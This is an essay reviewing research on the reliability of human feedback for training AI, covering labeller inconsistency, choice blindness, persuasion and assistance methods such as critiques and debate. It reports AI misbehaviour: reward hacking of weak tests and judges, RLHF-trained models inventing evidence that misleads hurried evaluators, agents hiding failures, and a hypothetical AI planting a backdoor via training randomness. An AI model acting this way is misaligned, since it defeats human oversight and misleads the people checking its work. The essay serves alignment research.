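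Real people don't hold a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, the general properties that people care about. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its value. The score people give is the same sum, but calculated with the strength they believe each feature has.

For example, suppose people value a valid program at 3 and a security vulnerability at −10. They miss the vulnerability in a valid program and score it 3. If they never notice a vulnerability in any program, their scores don't show how they value one, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the scores equally well. Now suppose they also score a valid program with an obvious vulnerability, and give it −7. The difference between the two scores reveals the value of −10, and a developer can correct the earlier 3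 to −7 even though the people who gave it missed the vulnerability. More generally, the feedback leaves no ambiguity if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that people believed they saw in the examples they scored.

The correction requires the developer to know that the first program has a vulnerability and that people missed it. A developer who knew this could have told them. In the payroll case, someone would have to know that tax codes change mid-month, which is what the reviewer didn't know. The method is more useful if a machine can detect features that people overlook but can't determine how much they matter.

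Lang and Forré accept that nobody has an exact model of what people believe. They prove that a more flexible model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but offer this as a preliminary proposal, without experiments.

### Does limited supervision leave a permanent error?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that human supervision leaves an error that more data, larger models and better training can't remove. In the information-theoretic version of the argument, information about the right answers passes from the world to the labels, and from the labels to the trained system. It can be lost on the way but not gained, so

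I(right answers; system) ≤ I(right answers; labels)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a certain level of accuracy needs more information than the labels carry, the system can't reach it.

The vault example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that in 10% of recordings that show a diamond, the diamond is actually gone. Labellers mark every recording that shows a diamond as safe. A system trained only on these labels can do no better than call all of these recordings safe, so it will be wrong on 10% of them, however many labels it gets.

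The paper's general theorem rests on three main assumptions. The first is that all the information available in training about the right answers comes through people. The second is that, with enough data, training finds whatever is best by the labels' standard. The third is that whatever is best by that standard falls short of the true best by some amount greater than zero. The theorem's conclusion, that the system's error exceeds the minimum by at least that amount, nearly restates the third assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that human supervision must leave an error. The important question is when the third assumption holds, and the paper's answers are uneven.

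The paper counts random labelling noise as one source of the permanent error, for instance, although such noise averages out over many labels and only slows learning. It also wrongly claims that if people's ratings are biased by different amounts for different policies, the policy they rate best must be worse than the true best. If people overrate every policy by 10% of its true value, the bias differs between policies, but the best policy still gets the highest rating.

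Losing information about particular cases doesn't always matter. In Lang and Forré's example, people miss the vulnerability in one program, but their feedback on another shows how much they dislike vulnerabilities. The loss is permanent only if nothing the system learns from other cases carries over.

The paper's experiments don't settle the matter. On real preference data, reward models trained on human labels alone were right less than half the time about which answer people preferred, which is worse than guessing. Their accuracy mostly rose with more data, in one case from 35% with 2,000 comparisons to 46% with 16,000, so there is no sign that it had reached a limit. This test also treats human preferences as the right answers, so it can't detect a gap between what people prefer and what is true. On school mathematics problems, adding another signal to the human-trained scores raised accuracy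 from 70% to 100%, but that signal was a check against the correct answer.

A narrower claim still seems correct. If no label depends on some fact, directly or through similar cases, training on labels alone can't make a system give weight to it. Rodriguez Dominguez points out that this limit disappears when training includes a sufficiently informative signal from another source, such as running the program. People can also supply the missing information by looking at the world state, and Lang and colleagues mention combining a few of these expensive evaluations with many cheap ones.

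How often people would have to check the computer itself depends on how heavily they penalise the hidden failures they find. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, suppose they check after a fraction c of the silent logs and give each hidden failure they find its true score of −5. Hiding a failure then scores −5c − 2(1 − c) on average, which is worse than the −4 for a visible failure only if c is more than two thirds. If they gave it −100 instead, checking just over 2% of the silent logs would be enough. Both figures assume that the agent can't affect what people find when they check, and this assumption fails in ARC's worst case.

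## How reliable human judgement proves in experiments

The people judging the vault and the installation log reason well from what they can see, but real people also contradict themselves, disagree with each other, and approve answers with visible faults. How often they do so depends heavily on what they have to judge, how much time they have, and whether training has already shaped the answers to win approval.

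### Giving the same answer twice

The oldest figures measure agreement between different people. In 2022, Leike estimated it at around 70 to 80% for labellers on OpenAI's tasks, which fits the 73% reported for WebGPT. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he contrasted this with the NeurIPS reviewing committees, whose agreement was 77% overall and 94% for papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight.

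The comparison is a little unfair to the labellers, because committees would agree more often by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), whereas two labellers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. On those assumptions, the committees' 77% agreement is about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and a labeller agreement rate of 75% is 50% of the way.

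Two people can disagree because their tastes differ, but one person who scores the same text twice should give it roughly the same score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked this in two public datasets of scores out of 100. People scored chatbots' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms. When one person had scored two very similar items, the researchers counted the pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

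They also report that the median annotator in PRISM was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with an overall rate of 20%. Both figures can be right only if annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than those with few, so the overall rate is probably more reliable.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person gave different scores to two identical items. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion but had to enter a number. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The Kanye answer, for example, could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator was thinking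 about. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content without asking the annotators. They also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common each explanation is.

Wording also affected the scores. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. When two requests in PluriHarms meant the same thing, people's scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

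Inconsistent annotators also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. Part of the effect may come from the scale, though, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

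These findings are a bigger problem for direct human reward, which scores each episode with a number, than for comparisons. A policy can learn despite random variation in the scores, but if the scores depend on wording, it can learn the wording. However, Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's preferences to be reasonably stable when one answer is clearly better than the other, but less stable on contested questions about harm, politics or emotional support.

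### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one the person rejected, then check whether the person notices. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applies the same test to the kind of comparison that labellers make for RLHF.

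Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair, and then explained their choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, this page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it. The page did not show the other answer or the letters A and B. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none of theirs.

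Many participants then defended the answer they had rejected. One participant had read two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and preferred the one that mentioned the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other explanation as specific and accurate, though it claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any swap when it happened.

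Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, so 91% is not an error rate for labels, and the original choices may have been sensible. People may also have trusted the page more than their memory of two unfamiliar texts. The result is better evidence about explanations. A developer might ask labellers to justify their choices as a check on quality, but Wu's participants wrote justifications for swapped answers that were as long as those for their real choices and took as much time.

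The participants' original choices matched the existing labels in the HH-RLHF dataset only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. Both figures are much closer than OpenAI's to the 50% expected by chance.

Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of them and training reward models on the result. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would be unlikely to notice. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left the reward model largely intact, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed what it had learned. People are probably also least sure of their judgement in close comparisons.

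AI judges had a different weakness: they usually gave in to explicit pressure to change their minds. Nine of the fifteen that Wu tested almost always objected when told calmly that they had chosen the other answer, but under pressure the typical judge gave in about 91% of the time.

### Experts who apply different standards

Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate AI-written answers about mental health, but their ratings agreed poorly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards for 45 to 60 minutes to find out why.

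One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user. A second cared most about whether the answer would lead someone to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI system couldn't know.

The clearest disagreement was about boundaries, meaning how well an answer made the AI system's limits plain. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. In the interview, he or she explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

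The disagreement about boundaries was mainly a difference of professional outlook. A longer explanation of the rubric would not have removed it unless the developer had also decided which standard was right. The developer could easily put that decision into an instruction, such as "give a low mark if the answer doesn't say it comes from an AI". The psychiatrists would then probably agree much more, but their agreement would only show that they had followed the instruction.

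The evidence is less clear for the other seven qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so Jafari and colleagues couldn't measure how much one person's marks would vary from day to day, and some of the apparent difference in outlook may be noise. They argue that the third psychiatrist's marks were coherent because this person marked the answers low for quality and high for potential harm. But their paper defines the harm scale inconsistently, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. If 5 was the best score, the psychiatrist who was strictest about quality saw the least harm in the answers.

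The psychiatrists disagreed as much about answers that might reinforce hallucinations as about answers on suicide. They disagreed least about answers on attention-deficit disorder. The study can't show which psychiatrist was right, because nobody followed real patients to see whether the answers helped. One of the psychiatrists also noted that no medical test can identify a good response.

### Confident answers and agreeable ones

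Checking facts takes more effort than noticing style, so we would expect labellers to rely too much on style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less, so a text could score well despite being wrong.

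The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in texts written without instructions about tone, but the crowdworkers found more. A labeller who relied on tone would therefore have penalised the more accurate texts.

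Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. This doesn't prove that people gave high marks because of the confident tone, since better answers may also sound more confident. The experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone themselves. Its main weakness is that they also supplied the expert ratings, and they knew what they expected to find. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly, but this is only preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

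People are also drawn to answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues studied this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The paper is often cited as evidence that people approve such flawed answers, but its human studies used a model explicitly told to deceive people, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Those studies are therefore evidence that people can be misled, but not that ordinary training makes a model mislead them.

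### Many claims in a short time

More recent experiments on persuasion suggest that the number of claims in a text can sway people, whether or not the claims are true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems competed with human experts at persuading people. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

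In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers measured the shift in opinion relative to people who had chatted about something non-political. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. The debaters then practised for eight hours against the AI system that had beaten them, which reduced the gap only slightly.

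The gap between the AI system and the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI system write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took over a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

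People were poor at noticing when a claim was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The people in these experiments were not labellers. Nobody asked them to check anything or paid them for being right, and political positions don't have correct answers as maths problems do. A labeller with a reference document and time to use it should do better. But a labeller with ten minutes to judge an answer containing 37 factual claims would have about 16 seconds for each. Limiting the length of answers might therefore improve labels more cheaply than hiring better labellers. Short answers could still persuade people, though, since the AI system shifted opinions by almost ten points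 even when it wrote as slowly and briefly as a person.

The effect also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The fading matters less for labelling, because a labeller's score affects training even if they later change their mind.

### Judging answers after training on approval

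Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval teaches it to exploit weaknesses in human judgement, even when nobody intends it to. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning and had people judge the models' answers before and after training.

For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and the model picked one and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before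 or after training.

Wen and colleagues used substitutes for the evaluators' judgements as the reward during training, because having evaluators supply it would have cost too much. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other on the judgements of people who had assessed answers to the same kind of question without a time limit. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

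The models hardly improved at either task, but people approved their answers more often. The table gives the results. A false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator judged correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
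| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. To illustrate the third row, suppose that half of a system's programs are correct and reviewers approve 80% of the correct ones. About 27% of the programs they approved would be faulty before training, and about 37% after.

The evaluators worked slightly harder on programs from the trained model, spending more time and writing more tests. But that model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators therefore relied more on their tests, which the programs often passed. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers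 were correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

On the reading task, the problem occurred even with a reward model trained on labels from people who had no time limit. That model's own mistakes may have been partly to blame, and having people give the reward directly would avoid only those mistakes.

There is serious doubt about whether the experiment shows what its title claims. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they call major bugs in the code. They think these bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via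 RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, reports that Wen has defended the setup as realistic, but finds the defence unpersuasive.

Chandna and colleagues question whether ordinary RLHF produced the misleading answers in this case, but they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. If the human judgements themselves are sound, the experiment still shows that people given a few minutes can get much worse at spotting wrong answers when the answers change, whatever caused the change. It isn't a sound basis for estimating how much RLHF normally misleads people.

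### When people are the better standard

Wen and colleagues could count people's mistakes only because other people, with no time limit, had already worked out the right answers. On the reading task, three to five people had established which answer was correct. On the programming task, people had written an average of 34 tests for each problem. The experiment therefore measures hurried human judgement against careful human judgement.

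The programming task is also an example of an automatic check going wrong. The reward came from two simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed them but failed others. An automatic test covers only what its author thought of, and can contain errors. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before.

Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared automatic tests with human review on code that an AI agent had written for open-source projects. Some of the code passed the projects' tests but was not good enough to merge, for reasons such as missing documentation. In 2026, OpenAI audited coding benchmarks and found that some of the tests were faulty. A faulty test can reject a correct program, and rerunning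 it will give the same wrong result.

Errors in automatic scoring can also go unnoticed. Wu mentions a bug in the scores of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples, but people found the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

People are also very reliable at some judgements. To check attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, and the crowdworkers correctly rated it lower than the other answer over 97% of the time. Agreement on whether an answer was a refusal reached 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. Even the crowdworkers who missed false claims in confident prose would be a good standard for whether an answer addresses the question.

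Human judgement is therefore the better standard when the available tests cover only part of what developers want and a competent person can see the rest. For example, an experienced programmer can read a program's code and judge whether it is easy to maintain. If a test covers everything that matters, as when a maths problem has a known answer, people add only mistakes and delay. In the payroll case, neither the tests nor the reviewer was enough.

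Reviewers also need more time for harder work, and a question they all understand the same way. They would all understand "Does this answer tell the user that it comes from an AI?" the same way, but the psychiatrists understood "Does it set good boundaries?" differently from one another. If competent reviewers hold different standards, someone has to choose one standard before the scores can mean anything.

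The hardest condition to meet is that the answers must not have been selected for being convincing. Separate reviewers whose scores never enter training aren't enough to meet it. Wen and colleagues used such reviewers, and the trained models still misled them because the reviewers shared the weaknesses of the people and tests that had shaped the reward. A second group is a better standard than the original labellers only if it has something they lacked, such as several hours instead of three minutes, a larger set of tests, or access to the computer on which the program ran.

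## Whether AI assistance can make human judgement good enough

Supporters of human feedback can accept all this evidence of error and still argue that, with enough help, ordinary judgement might come close to informed judgement even on difficult work. People can often judge work that they couldn't have produced, and an AI tool can supply some of what a hurried reviewer lacks, such as a close reading of the whole tenancy agreement.

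### Is it easier to judge work than to produce it?

The reply depends on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which Leike defends in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If he is right, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI system that produces the work.

Leike's clearest examples are formal problems. Suppose someone has to set 50 switches so that 200 conditions all hold, each involving three switches. There are about a million billion possible settings, but anyone given a setting can check the 200 conditions one at a time. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. He also points to games, where spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and to peer review, which takes about a hundredth as long as producing the paper.

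The switches are easy to check because the proposed answer contains everything the checker needs. Confirming that a program has no serious fault is harder, because the checker must rule out every possible fault. It is much easier to confirm a fault once someone supplies an input that makes the program fail. Leike's main argument for assistance in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* is that people are bad at finding bugs but can check a bug that a model has pointed out.

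Leike names several exceptions himself. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. (Cryptography also supplies examples in his favour. At his talk, a member of the audience pointed out that everyone can verify a digital signature, while forging one without the secret key is very hard.)

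A more worrying exception is work designed to mislead. Leike imagines a malicious AI system that writes training code and plants a backdoor in the resulting model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the code. Leike also leaves open whether evaluating a program is easier than writing one when reviewers can't run it because it might be dangerous. Rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

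These exceptions matter more for training than for everyday life. Training on approval adjusts a policy over millions of attempts towards whatever its judges approve of, with or without any intent to deceive. Phone makers and conference authors also try to impress their judges, but they don't adjust their work over nearly as many attempts. The policy's output may therefore be closer to the adversarial case than to the NeurIPS papers.

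People also have to do the evaluating, even when it is easy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without visible AI involvement, but the figure was below 30% for the heaviest users of AI. Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take slightly more effort. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code.

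### Critiques

The simplest kind of assistance is a list of possible flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built such a tool at OpenAI for judging summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Their method had four steps:

1. Labellers write example summaries, and the researchers train a model on them.
2. Labellers write critiques of the model's summaries and mark which critiques are helpful. The researchers train the model on these too.
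3. The model writes eight critiques of a new summary. Software removes duplicates and sorts the rest by how likely the model thinks people are to find them helpful.
4. A labeller compares the summary and the critiques with the original text, then adopts, edits or ignores each critique, adds any others and rates the summary.

Labellers found about 50% more flaws with this help and took little extra time. They found a flaw in 78% of the model's summaries with help, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

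More criticism isn't necessarily better, since labellers might accept whatever the model suggests. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's help. The people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of critiques valid in both conditions, 73% without help and 71% with it.

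If help never makes people miss a flaw they would have found alone, these figures show how much the critiques contributed. Let m be the chance that the critiques lead a labeller to a planted flaw she would otherwise have missed. Then

0.27 + (1 − 0.27) × m = 0.45

which gives m ≈ 0.25. The critiques therefore recovered about a quarter of what people missed, and more than half of the planted flaws still got through. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though labellers also found more serious ones. Leike thought the result surprisingly strong for a model that wasn't superhuman, but suggested that one reason might be that the labellers hadn't been very careful to begin with.

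An assistant may also fail to mention flaws that it can detect. The researchers found that the model was better at telling good summaries from bad than at naming what was wrong with them. Leike called the difference surprisingly small, but worried that it didn't shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues did find that larger models criticised their own work better, even though that work was harder to criticise. They had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would continue under reinforcement learning.

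In his talk, Leike recommends planted flaws as a general test of assistance. Researchers would insert a subtle flaw into a real answer, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random, and measure how often the evaluators find the flaw with and without help. However, an assistant might learn to recognise signs of tampering that real flaws wouldn't have.

### Debate

A critic has no opponent, so nobody rebuts a misleading critique. In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge. Each presents its case, reads the other's, and replies for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then picks a winner, and in training the winner gets the reward.

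Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In the payroll example, one debater would say that the faster program is safe. The other could answer that tax codes change during the month and name the log that shows it. The judge would then only have to look at that log instead of studying the whole program.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of the 2024 experiments. Khan and others found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. Zachary Kenton and others, who used weaker AI models as judges in place of people, found that without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

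Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people. They asked each person which of two statements about a little-known technology was true, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

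This is some of the best evidence that debate helps human judges, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two statements. As Condorcet's theorem would suggest, accuracy rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers pooled judges' votes and weighted them by confidence. Larger panels would help only up to a point, because judges who read the same debate can be misled by the same arguments. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

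The same experiments included AI judges. Five commercial models were right 85 to 93% of the time before reading any debate, so a developer would have got more correct answers to these questions by asking one of them than by relying on the human judges. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the researchers had made sure that many of them started out wrong. Debate did not reliably improve the models' answers.

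In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with an AI system could do better than the system alone. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person could question a language model that had got exactly three of their four questions right. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

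Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a very short debate. Reading the arguments gave no significant overall benefit. It made people less inclined to follow the model, which helped when the model was wrong but also led them to reject some of its correct answers. Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was initially wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

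Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment with more optimistic results, in which people working with a model did better than either people or models alone. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who followed debates about COVID-19 judged 70.1% of claims correctly. AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people got 78.5% right.

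Debate may be more useful for reducing reward hacking during training than for improving single judgements. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The model being trained wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

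Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when an automatic check of the answers supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training with the automatic check.

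This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. People may be just as vulnerable, since the number of claims strongly predicted changes of opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but only a model judged these debates.

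### Giving each case to the better judge

Xu and colleagues saved labour by asking people only about cases where a machine was unsure. Dividing the work this way can also improve accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) divided it according to an AI rater's confidence. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed.

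The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, people did better, by 71.3% to 60.5%. If people judge those 280 and the AI rater judges the rest, where it is right about 92.4% of the time, the combined accuracy is

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% ≈ 89.3%

So both kinds of rater contributed something, although people judged only about one sentence in seven.

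The researchers then tried to help people with the difficult sentences by showing them different parts of the AI rater's work. Showing its reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but misled people when it was wrong. Showing two traces in favour of opposite verdicts, a one-round debate, made no difference. Only search results with selected quotations helped overall. They raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI rater's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

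Practice may explain part of the last improvement, because some of the people who gave the assisted ratings had taken part in earlier rounds. By a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance. The quotations no longer helped these practised raters, and seeing the AI rater's verdict and confidence made their ratings worse.

As with Xu and colleagues' method, nobody corrects the AI rater's confident mistakes. At 91.3% accuracy, the combined system made about 167 errors. About 125 of them were on sentences that no human rater had checked, because the AI rater's confidence was high. People could check a random sample of these sentences to estimate how common such errors are, but errors outside the sample would remain.

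An AI's confidence may not always be a good guide to where people can help, because an AI reviewer that overlooks a problem entirely has no reason to be unsure about it and pass it to a person. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the instruction files that developers write for AI coding agents. AI reviewers mostly commented on formatting, consistency and broken references, while people more often noticed what was missing, out of date or unjustified. Given the same change and the full project, three AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed. The test was strict, and it couldn't count problems that only the AI reviewers found because it started from human concerns.

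AI reviewers do better where the standard is more technical. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, where survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey recorded opinions of the reviews and did not count the errors they caught.

### Tasks with no answer to check

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure whether the judges were right. Human judgement is really needed for tasks such as writing a story or planning an experiment, where an expert can judge the result but no automatic check can. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to train on such tasks when expert time is scarce.

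Their method is a form of online relabelling. The reward model is an AI judge about as capable as the policy. At each update, an expert gave written feedback on the policy's latest work, and the researchers taught the judge to grade more like the expert. In some versions, they waited until the expert's scores began to fall before collecting more feedback. They tested the method on short stories and on plans for AI alignment experiments.

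Training directly on the expert's scores for the stories took roughly 150,000 judgements. When the researchers retrained the judge on the written feedback, the policy achieved about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and the full improvement with three times fewer. For the experiment plans, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer. Changing only the judge's instructions needed even fewer judgements, but achieved at most about 35% of the improvement.

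A judge trained on the expert's numerical scores without the written feedback became unreliable within 200 training steps of each update, even with as much data as the most thorough version of the method. This suggests that people who score episodes should also explain their scores. If each judgement took 20 minutes, 150,000 of them would take 50,000 hours, and a twentieth as many would take 2,500 hours.

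However, the "expert" was a stronger language model. Its scores varied somewhat, but unlike the psychiatrists, it didn't get tired or belong to a school of thought. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice. Most importantly, they defined success by the expert's score, so the method reduces the need for expert judgement but doesn't improve it.

### When the assistant is wrong

The original proposal was attractive because it put no learned model between people and the policy. With an assistant, the standard becomes human judgement plus a model, whose errors can get into the labels. In the summary experiment, for example, a model trained on people's opinions of helpfulness set the order in which labellers saw the critiques, a role much like a reward model's.

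An AI assistant's critiques are only suggestions, which a labeller can check and reject, whereas nobody checks a reward model's score before the policy trains on it. This is an improvement as long as the labeller does check. A false critique then wastes only a minute or two, and flaws the assistant misses leave her no worse off than she would be without it, unless a short list of flaws makes her think there are no others.

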